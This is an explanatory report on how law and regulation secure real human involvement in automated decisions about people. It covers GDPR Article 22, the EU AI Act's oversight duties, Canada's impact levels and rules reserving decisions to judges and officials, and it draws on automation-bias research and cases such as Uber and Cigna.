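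Enforcement took time. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, records an October 2023 ruling that Uber had failed to comply, with a penalty of €584,000. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account closures, following a complaint that a French human rights group had lodged in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying in a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the suspensions were usually brief. A case with no human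 involvement is easier to prove than one with a token reviewer, where the authority has to show what the reviewer did during the working day.

### A checklist for real involvement

For that purpose an auditor needs something more concrete than the word "meaningful". The most detailed official attempt to provide it is the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft published that March. The final guidelines followed in July, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the Dutch government's Digital Government website. The authority warns that the draft is not a checklist, since not every question suits every process. Still, most of its questions, and the legal tests above, can be reduced to five things an auditor can look for.

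| What the reviewer needs | Signs of real involvement | Signs of a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the underlying file and can add facts or contact the person | Sees a score and a button |
| Time | Workload set by how long a file takes to read | Workload set by how many outputs the software produces |
| Competence | Could make the decision without the software, and knows where the software tends to fail | Knows only how to operate the screen |
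| Authority | Can overturn the output without penalty | Has to justify every departure, but never an agreement |
| Actual departures | Catches errors, including ones planted as a test | Almost never disagrees, and nobody has checked whether that is right |

A reviewer first needs more than the information the software had, because otherwise they can do little more than repeat its calculation. In one of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human quickly sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a blank address field counts against someone whose address is legally protected. The order of information also matters, because a reviewer who reads "potential fraudster" before opening the file tends to interpret the file in that light. The authority suggests having reviewers judge some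 cases before they see the software's output.

Competence includes some understanding of the software. An Austrian court, cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, held that the controller must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the results uncritically. If one person cannot master both the subject and the system, as may happen in medicine, the authority proposes using a team.

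People may have formal authority to overrule a system but be discouraged from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories, which advisers were allowed to change. The advisers' handbook stated that the system logged every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning against correcting profiles "because the Ministry will check it". *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, also mentions heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines. Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that advisers changed fewer than one in 100 of the assigned categories.

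A rate that low needs interpreting, even though it looks damning. Suppose a bank employee reviews 300 automated refusals a day and overturns 0.5 per cent of them, or three every two days. In a working day of seven and a half hours with no breaks, the employee has 90 seconds for each file. The screen shows the score, the bank's limit and the three factors that counted most, but no bank statements. The employee is an experienced lender and may overturn any refusal, but must first write a paragraph of explanation for a supervisor, whereas confirming a refusal takes one click.

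Whether an override rate of 0.5 per cent is too low depends on how often the software is wrong. If a senior officer at the bank rereads a random sample at leisure and finds that 4 per cent of the refusals are mistakes, then about 12 of the 300 customers are wrongly refused each day. The reviewer corrects at most one or two of these, which leaves more than 2,000 a year uncorrected. If only 0.6 per cent of the refusals are mistakes, there are fewer than two a day, and a reviewer with the same override rate may be catching most of them.

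The bank can test whether its reviewer catches the software's mistakes by planting some, a method the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends and calls mystery shopping. Suppose that over 20 working days the bank adds 40 files marked as rejected that should obviously have been approved. If the reviewer overturns five, the detection rate is 12.5 per cent, and even allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be above 27 per cent. Proper review would be expensive. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, a day's 300 files take 50 hours, and the bank needs seven reviewers instead of one.

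On the 4 per cent assumption, the bank would probably lose in court. Its employee has authority and competence but does not meet WP251's requirement to consider all the relevant data, and the planted errors show that the review has little influence on the results. The 0.6 per cent case is harder to decide. Human and software agree 99.5 per cent of the time, which is surely "almost all cases" in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment, yet the reviewer is doing the job well. A court cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether a good reviewer is checking good software or the reviewer has stopped reading. It would also have to look at the process, and the SCHUFA judgment gives no guidance on how to weigh that against the agreement rate.

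### What reviewers do in experiments and at work

Automation bias, which the AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Research on it predates the current rules, and the usual starting point is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which appeared in a law journal in 2022. Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. All three approaches assume that people can recognise and correct a bad output, but the research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot. If so, Green argues, the policies make matters worse, because they reduce scrutiny of the software without fixing its flaws.

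Many of the experiments that Green's article reviews used volunteers with no experience of the task, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues had 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. Oversight therefore did not prevent the generic system's discrimination, even though the participants had the competence that WP251 asks for. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants put their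 company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the AI.

AI recommendations can strongly influence the people making a decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the exact figure may not apply to hiring in a company. But the Commission's experiment, with professionals, found an effect in the same direction.

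*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those with correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it gives some reason to doubt that training is enough to prevent automation bias.

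Some of the problem comes from how organisations set up the task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. This fits the Polish job centres, and it makes the bank's requirement to write a paragraph for the supervisor look like a mistake. The bank may have meant the paragraph to prevent careless overrides, but staff can avoid writing it by agreeing with the AI. The study also found that people who were sceptical about AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, so the bank's choice of reviewer matters too.

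Outside the laboratory, reviews can be much shorter than 90 seconds a file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for the news organisation ProPublica on the American health insurer Cigna. Software compared diagnoses with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for them, and passed mismatches to company doctors to sign. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine care and that it did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. That may be true, but it does not address whether a doctor decided. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and under WP251 a European insurer would find it very hard to present such signatures as human involvement.

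The evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show wrong risk scores for some families. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike the reviewers at Cigna, they could look up the family's records, had the caller's account in front of them, and were making the kind of decision they had made before the software arrived.

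### Responsibility or blame

Several researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the failures, that human sign-off serves mainly to shift blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person who signs off a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car built to absorb a crash, the employee takes the impact when a system fails, which protects the organisation that chose the system. Ben Wagner, whose work the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes, studied moderators on a large social network who had a few seconds to judge each item that software had flagged. Wagner concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. At a regulators' event in 2024, Green and Wagner both warned that reviewers can be blamed for an employer's decision to use bad software.

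The objection is strongest where the reviewer has responsibility without influence, as the token reviewer of Article 22 does. The reviewer's signature removes the customer's protection under the article, and the reviewer can be disciplined over a file they had no time to read. Having no human at all would at least be more honest, since the bank would then need an exception under the article and have to offer a review.

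Regulators reply that none of this is inevitable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data processing by the EU's own institutions, analysed common misconceptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a follow-up checklist, the EDPS (2026) takes the position that how well oversight works depends on how organisations design and carry it out, and that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust arrangements. The Dutch Data Protection Authority insists that the organisation remains responsible for the whole process. It says reviewers should not be punished for overruling the software, though they may still have to answer for poor decisions. It also recognises that monitoring can backfire, because people who feel watched may be less inclined to question the output.

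Some experiments support the idea that design helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before seeing the recommendation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least. An employer who wants careful reviewers therefore has to choose a slower, less popular tool and pay for the extra hours.

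On the evidence so far, the regulators are right that human oversight can be real, and the critics are right that organisations will skimp on it if nobody checks. Under Article 22's wording, a bank gains most by spending as little as possible on a reviewer who passes for a decision-maker. Design and workload limits cost money, and good intentions are unlikely to outweigh that for long. Audits change this incentive, provided that the organisation has to produce the results. The GDPR already makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance, and the Amsterdam court took this seriously when it held Uber's lack of explanation against the company, without requiring the drivers to prove what had happened in Kraków. If Uber had been able to show how often its staff cleared drivers whom the software had flagged, the three drivers might well have lost.

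## Lists of high-risk uses: the EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to the use their provider intends. Software for assessing people's creditworthiness is therefore high-risk whether it refuses applicants by itself or advises a credit officer who decides every case. A token reviewer may help a bank avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard, summarising draft guidelines from the European Commission, explains that human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the Act because it cannot change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

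### Eight areas and an exemption

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product, as with many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas and include most of the decisions about individual people. The examples below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an online copy of the list.

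| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions; marking; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services | Public benefits; creditworthiness; emergency calls |
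| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to research and apply the law; influencing elections |

This criterion covers some harms that Article 22 misses. Traffic-control software, for example, is on the list although it makes no decision about any identifiable person. However, in its draft examples, the European Commission counts software that sets health insurance premiums as a listed use and leaves out software that handles claims on the same policies. On that reading, a system like the one Cigna used to reject claims would not be high-risk if a private insurer ran it in the EU, whereas a public authority's system for deciding on healthcare benefits would be. The privately insured patient would have to rely on the GDPR.

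The Commission can add uses to Annex III only if they fall within its eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Among other factors, it must weigh how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Reversibility therefore affects which uses are listed, but nobody assesses it for individual decisions.

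Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work.

The Commission's examples on public benefits show which software it would treat as high-risk. Software that translates an application is exempt, and so is a chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about the claim is not exempt. Software that flags suspicious applications for a human investigator is high-risk, even though the investigator decides whether there was fraud, because the flag determines who faces delay and extra scrutiny.

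The examples in the guidelines do not fit neatly with the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas's reading that only a system's intended purpose matters. Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. If the handler reads only the summary, the software determines what the handler knows about the patient. However, the provider classifies the system before selling it and cannot check how a busy office uses it two years later.

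The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a provider cannot claim it by arguing that its ranking of job applicants only prepares for the recruiter's choice. This rule matters more than the four conditions because most software that evaluates people profiles them.

Providers classify their own systems, subject to checks by national authorities. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's sales material promotes those uses. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes a provider itself, with all of a provider's duties.

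### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14's oversight requirement is mainly a design rule that the provider must meet. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

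The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions. The second is to remain aware of automation bias. The provider might display the error rate next to each recommendation, but the article requires only awareness of the bias, not proof that the overseer has overcome it. The third is to interpret the output correctly. An overseer who sees "0.82" needs to know whether it is a probability, a rank or a measure of the system's confidence.

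The remaining two concern power over the system. The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to intervene or halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. What counts as safe depends on the system. Stopping a recruitment tool leaves applications unread, but stopping software that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout unless another control takes over.

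Human oversight only works if the people doing it are qualified, so Article 26 obliges the deployer, such as a bank or benefits office, to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The rest of the article, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

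Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It does not set a number of overseers, a minimum time per file or a share of cases that someone must check.

### Supervision without a human decision

None of these duties requires a person to decide a case. The Act defines an AI system as one whose outputs may include "decisions", and the duty to inform people covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. One system that the Commission classes as high-risk checks an application for social benefits against outside databases and then generates the decision. A provider may sell such a system if it meets the requirements, although other laws may still prevent this.

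Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the overseer override any output but does not require them to consider every one. Suppose a bank's software refuses 300 loans in a day, and the overseer examines 15 of them, finds no fault and lets the system run. The bank has overseen all 300 refusals, although no human decided the 285 that the overseer did not examine. A supervisory authority might say that 15 files are too few for the risk and demand a larger sample or a better alarm, but Article 14 would not let it impose a general rule that a human must decide every application.

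That rule has to come from somewhere else. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so the bank still needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the 285 refusals. The Act describes a court's final decision as a human activity, but only in a non-binding recital.

### Where the Act comes close to reserving a decision

Some rules on policing and facial recognition require more than supervision. Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These rules do not cover an airport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph, which is not remote biometric identification.

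Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires a prior human decision, but only on whether the person on the camera is the person in the database. Article 14(5) does not cover the decision about what to do next. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have significant consequences and allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The system's logs must identify whoever verified a match.

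The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, so national legislatures could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

Even where a country drops the two-person rule, the police must still follow a weaker one. Article 5(3) covers live identification in public places, such as cameras that check passers-by against a watch list, and Article 26(10) covers later searches of recorded footage. Under both, the police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "solely" on the system's output. One officer is enough to satisfy this, and the Act does not specify how much that officer must do, so the review could be a token one. The wording is also narrower than Article 22 of the GDPR, since it covers only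 adverse decisions and only legal effects.

The Act also reserves to people the decision whether to search at all. Police may use live identification only for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes, and only in countries whose law allows it. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand, or receive the request within 24 hours in urgent cases. The limit is 48 hours for searches of recorded footage, which need no authorisation when police are first identifying a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

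Article 5(1)(d) instead bans a type of system, AI that assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. On its wording, "solely" here describes the evidence, not whether a human took part, so an inspector's careful review of every prediction does not make the system lawful. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The article therefore bans software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his debts, address and temperament, but not software that helps a detective compare his phone's movements with the times of burglaries after a witness has named him. It reserves to people the step of turning facts into suspicion.

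### What the 2026 amendment changed

The rules in Article 5 on crime prediction and live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They would have taken effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

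The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 14, and the amending regulation contains no change to Article 26. The regulation did change several provisions around them.

Under the most important exception, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new dates only once its design changes significantly. The exception also covers units of the same type and model sold later. If a bank bought scoring software in 2027, for example, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to that software until its design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The delay therefore also gives providers 16 more months to put Annex III systems on the market under this exception.

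The Commission can now limit Article 14 for AI in some regulated products, if the law on those products already gives at least equal protection. The Act's main requirements no longer apply to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules. The general duty to train staff in AI is now weaker, requiring organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level. However, Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

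There is still little guidance on how to carry out oversight. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 and appeared as a draft on 19 May. They are not binding, and they leave compliance, including oversight, to later guidelines. The amendment adds Article 26 to the provisions that the Commission must explain, so deployers should eventually get advice as well as providers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide that explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

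It is hard to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether the overseer notices a wrong output. Article 14 does not specify which of these a provider has to supply.

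### Canada's four levels of impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases its requirements on the size of a system's impact. It binds federal departments, but not provinces or companies, and the government can amend it without Parliament because it is an administrative policy. It covers systems that make administrative decisions and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. As under the AI Act, a department cannot avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision.

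Before putting a system into service, the department answers a questionnaire and publishes the result. The questions cover effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, on ecosystems, and on communities, which Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the answers into a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels.

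| Level | Score | Typical effect | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

At its upper two levels, the directive requires a human to make the final decision in every case, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. It also explicitly uses the reversibility and duration of effects as criteria. An older version of the questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, distinguished the levels by these two. The newer text lists them alongside the context and the risks of the data, so a high score no longer necessarily means that the effects are permanent.

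A weakness of the scoring is that departments can lower a system's impact score by taking precautions, such as consulting experts and checking the quality of their data. Better data may well make a wrong refusal less likely, but it doesn't help a person who is wrongly refused. Under the tool's method, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions can deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. A system that scores 56 per cent would then drop to about 48 per cent, from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

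### One benefit claim under both systems

Suppose someone loses a job and claims unemployment benefit from an agency that decides 2,000 claims a day. The agency's software compares the claim with the employer's records, classifies the claimant as having resigned, and recommends refusing the claim.

The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act include one that checks whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the recommendation influences the outcome. The provider must design the software so that a case handler can see the basis for each recommendation, know how often such recommendations are wrong, and overrule them. The benefits agency must appoint trained overseers and tell the claimant that it uses the system.

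Under the AI Act, the agency could then let the software send the refusals while a few case handlers check a sample. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter. Refusing a statutory benefit has a legal effect, so without a human decision the agency would need an exception, in practice an authorising law. A claimant refused in December 2026 cannot rely on the AI Act's duties, and if the agency's software was in service before December 2027 and keeps its design, those duties may not protect claimants until August 2030.

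In Canada, where unemployment benefit is a federal matter, the answer depends on the score. The department could argue that the impact of a wrong refusal is moderate and reversible, since the claimant can ask it to reconsider and receive the arrears. If the score is 42 per cent, the system is at Level II and may refuse claims alone. If it is 60 per cent, perhaps because many claimants have no other income, the system is at Level III and an officer must make the final decision on all 2,000 claims. At ten minutes each, that takes 333 hours a day, the work of about 45 officers working seven and a half hours each. The department fills in the questionnaire itself and has a strong reason to prefer the lower score.

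The AI Act classifies the software by its purpose, and the Canadian tool scores the project as a whole, so neither measures what the refusal does to this particular claimant. Arrears paid three months later undo most of the damage for a claimant with savings, but not for one who has been evicted in the meantime. The department's records would show both refusals as reversed.

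## Decisions reserved to judges, officials and doctors

Italian law bars software from deciding either a €200 debt claim or a murder trial, whatever the ruling's effect on the people concerned. Laws of this type apply based on which office makes the decision or what kind of reasoning it requires. They are easier to apply than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose threshold is the effect on the person, because it is always clear whether a court is making the decision. They often leave unclear how much of the work leading up to the decision software may do.

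### Courts

France has restricted the use of automated profiles in court since 1978. Its data protection act of that year barred officials and companies from using such a profile as the sole basis of a decision about someone's conduct, and barred judges from basing such a decision on one even in part. The stricter rule for judges remains in Article 47 of the current version, under which no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A French judge therefore may not base such a decision on a risk score, even after also considering the case carefully. American courts have been more permissive. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when they pass sentence, provided that the score does not determine the result.

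The French rule is strict, but it covers only software that evaluates someone's personality. Courts may still use software to search case law, calculate maintenance payments or draft a ruling on a boundary dispute. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a judge can be swayed by a score without mentioning it in the judgment.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, covers all judicial work. Article 15, as printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), always reserves to magistrates, who in Italy include prosecutors, "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", on the assessment of facts and evidence, and on the adoption of measures. Software may rate a witness's account as implausible, but the magistrate must decide whether to believe the witness. The justice ministry regulates the use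 of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administration. Until the EU's AI Act is fully implemented, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. The article does not mention drafting. A judge who signs a machine's draft has formally adopted the measure, even though the software may have chosen which facts to discuss.

In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) have the most emphatic ban on AI decisions of the four texts, but also allow the most uses of AI. Whatever the state of the technology, AI "shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case". Its results are for reference only, judges may decline to use it, and whoever makes the decision is accountable for it. The opinions also call on courts to develop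 software that finds similar cases, generates legal documents, sorts simple cases from complex ones, helps to trace and seize property, and warns of rulings that deviate from the usual standards. A judge may ignore such a warning, but courts may use AI results in supervising judges as well as in deciding cases. Judges will therefore probably be reluctant to deviate, given the similar pressure in the Polish job centres, where advisers knew that the system logged each correction.

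Chinese courts already relied heavily on such tools before the opinions appeared. Chen's *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system* says the Supreme People's Court reported that AI had a role in every verdict. The court has kept the same principle since then. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

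For the EU as a whole, the nearest equivalent is Recital 61 of the AI Act, under which AI can support judges but should not replace them. The binding part of the Act merely classifies software as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission puts software that drafts judgments in this class, so a court may use it once the provider and the court meet the Act's requirements. Software for purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, is exempt from the high-risk rules.

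| Text | Operative words | What it leaves to software | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 47 | A ruling on behaviour may not "be based on" automated evaluation of personality | Any task that does not evaluate the person | Statute |
| Italy, Article 15 | Decisions on law, facts, evidence and measures are "always reserved" to the magistrate | Court organisation and clerical work; support for the magistrate | Statute |
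| China, 2022 opinions | AI may not substitute for the judge "in any case" | Research, drafting, sorting cases, warnings about unusual rulings | Judicial policy for all courts |
| EU, Recital 61 | "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" | Research and drafting, as high-risk uses; clerical work | Non-binding recital |

Only the French rule restricts what a judge may take into account. The others reserve the final decision to the judge, so a judge who accepts every draft can still formally comply with them. China has no dedicated statute on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, so a defendant there who suspects that software decided the case has to rely on general procedural law and the court's own policy.

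### Officials and the discretion test

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is a binding ruling in an individual case, such as a permit, a refusal or a fee notice.

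In German law, officials have discretion (*Ermessen*) over the outcome when the law says that an authority "may" do something, so two officials could lawfully reach different results on the same facts. They have a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when the courts accept, within limits, their judgment of whether the conditions for an outcome are met. Examination marks and appraisals of civil servants are the standard examples. Vague wording alone does not create a margin, because the courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means.

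The section restricts only acts that software issues entirely by itself. A program may still sort the file and propose an answer to an official, who then exercises the discretion. The section does not cover German tax and social security law, which have their own rules on automated decisions. Those rules have no discretion test and instead require an official to step in when there is reason to. A taxpayer can bring this about by writing in the tax return's field for explanations.

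In 2018 France's Parliament widened the power of public bodies to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, partly because they feared that self-learning software would end up setting its own rules. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 the Council upheld the law but read it strictly. The authority must set the rules and criteria in advance, and must control the software well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the software handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its rules without the authority's control and validation.

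### A parking charge and a hardship waiver

Suppose a town's bylaw says the town "shall" charge €35 to any driver who overstays in a paid bay and "may" waive the charge in cases of undue hardship. A camera records a car overstaying by two hours. The driver, who has just lost her job, asks for a waiver.

In Germany, software could issue the €35 notice if a law permitted automation, because the town has no choice about whether to charge or how much. The example is a charge because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover ordinary German parking fines. Those fines penalise regulatory offences, and the statute that covers them gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue an offence at all. In 2018, France replaced its fines for unpaid street parking with a charge set by local councils.

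Under German law, if a town "may" waive a driver's charge in cases of undue hardship, an official has to decide on the waiver because the word "may" gives the town discretion. If the town "shall" waive the charge in such cases, it has no discretion. It probably has no margin of assessment either, because a court would normally review the meaning of "undue hardship" in full, even though the term is vague. A law could then let software decide the driver's request, although the facts are the same and the question is just as hard. The German test depends on how legislators drafted the power, which is a rough guide to how much judgment a case needs.

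In France, whether a program may decide a parking charge alone depends on how it works. A program that charges €35 for an overstay may do so, because it applies a rule that the town can explain. A program that waives the charge for anyone with an income below €1,000 a month could also satisfy the Constitutional Council, since the town fixed the criterion in advance. It might still be unlawful on another ground, because French administrative law expects an authority with discretion to examine the particular circumstances. The program would ignore, for example, that a driver with an income of €1,050 supports three children.

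A program that learns from past waivers and keeps adjusting itself cannot be the sole basis for the decision. This rule is harder to apply to a model that the town trained once and then froze. Such a model no longer revises its rules, but the town would have to explain in detail why it refused this driver, and citing a low score from the model would not explain the refusal. If the driver mentions that she is ill, the town may not decide by algorithm alone, because the statute forbids public bodies from doing so when the processing includes health data. A person must also handle any administrative appeal she makes against the charge or the refusal.

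### Pressure on the discretion test

The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) amended the Administrative Procedure Act in July but left Section 35a unchanged. The federal interior ministry has since drafted further changes, and *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) reports a plan for deemed approval, under which a company could treat its application as granted after three months. The approval would then take effect without a decision by a human or a machine.

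Bavaria's parliament has passed a law that will let AI take discretionary decisions in the state's authorities, in principle in every kind of administrative procedure, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The minister in charge, Florian Herrmann, named subsidies, procurement, the admission of traders to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible places to start. People can still challenge these decisions in court. The newspaper describes the decisions as "AI-supported", which leaves open whether an official must sign them. If software decides alone, the law can authorise this under Article 22 of the GDPR only if it also lays down suitable safeguards.

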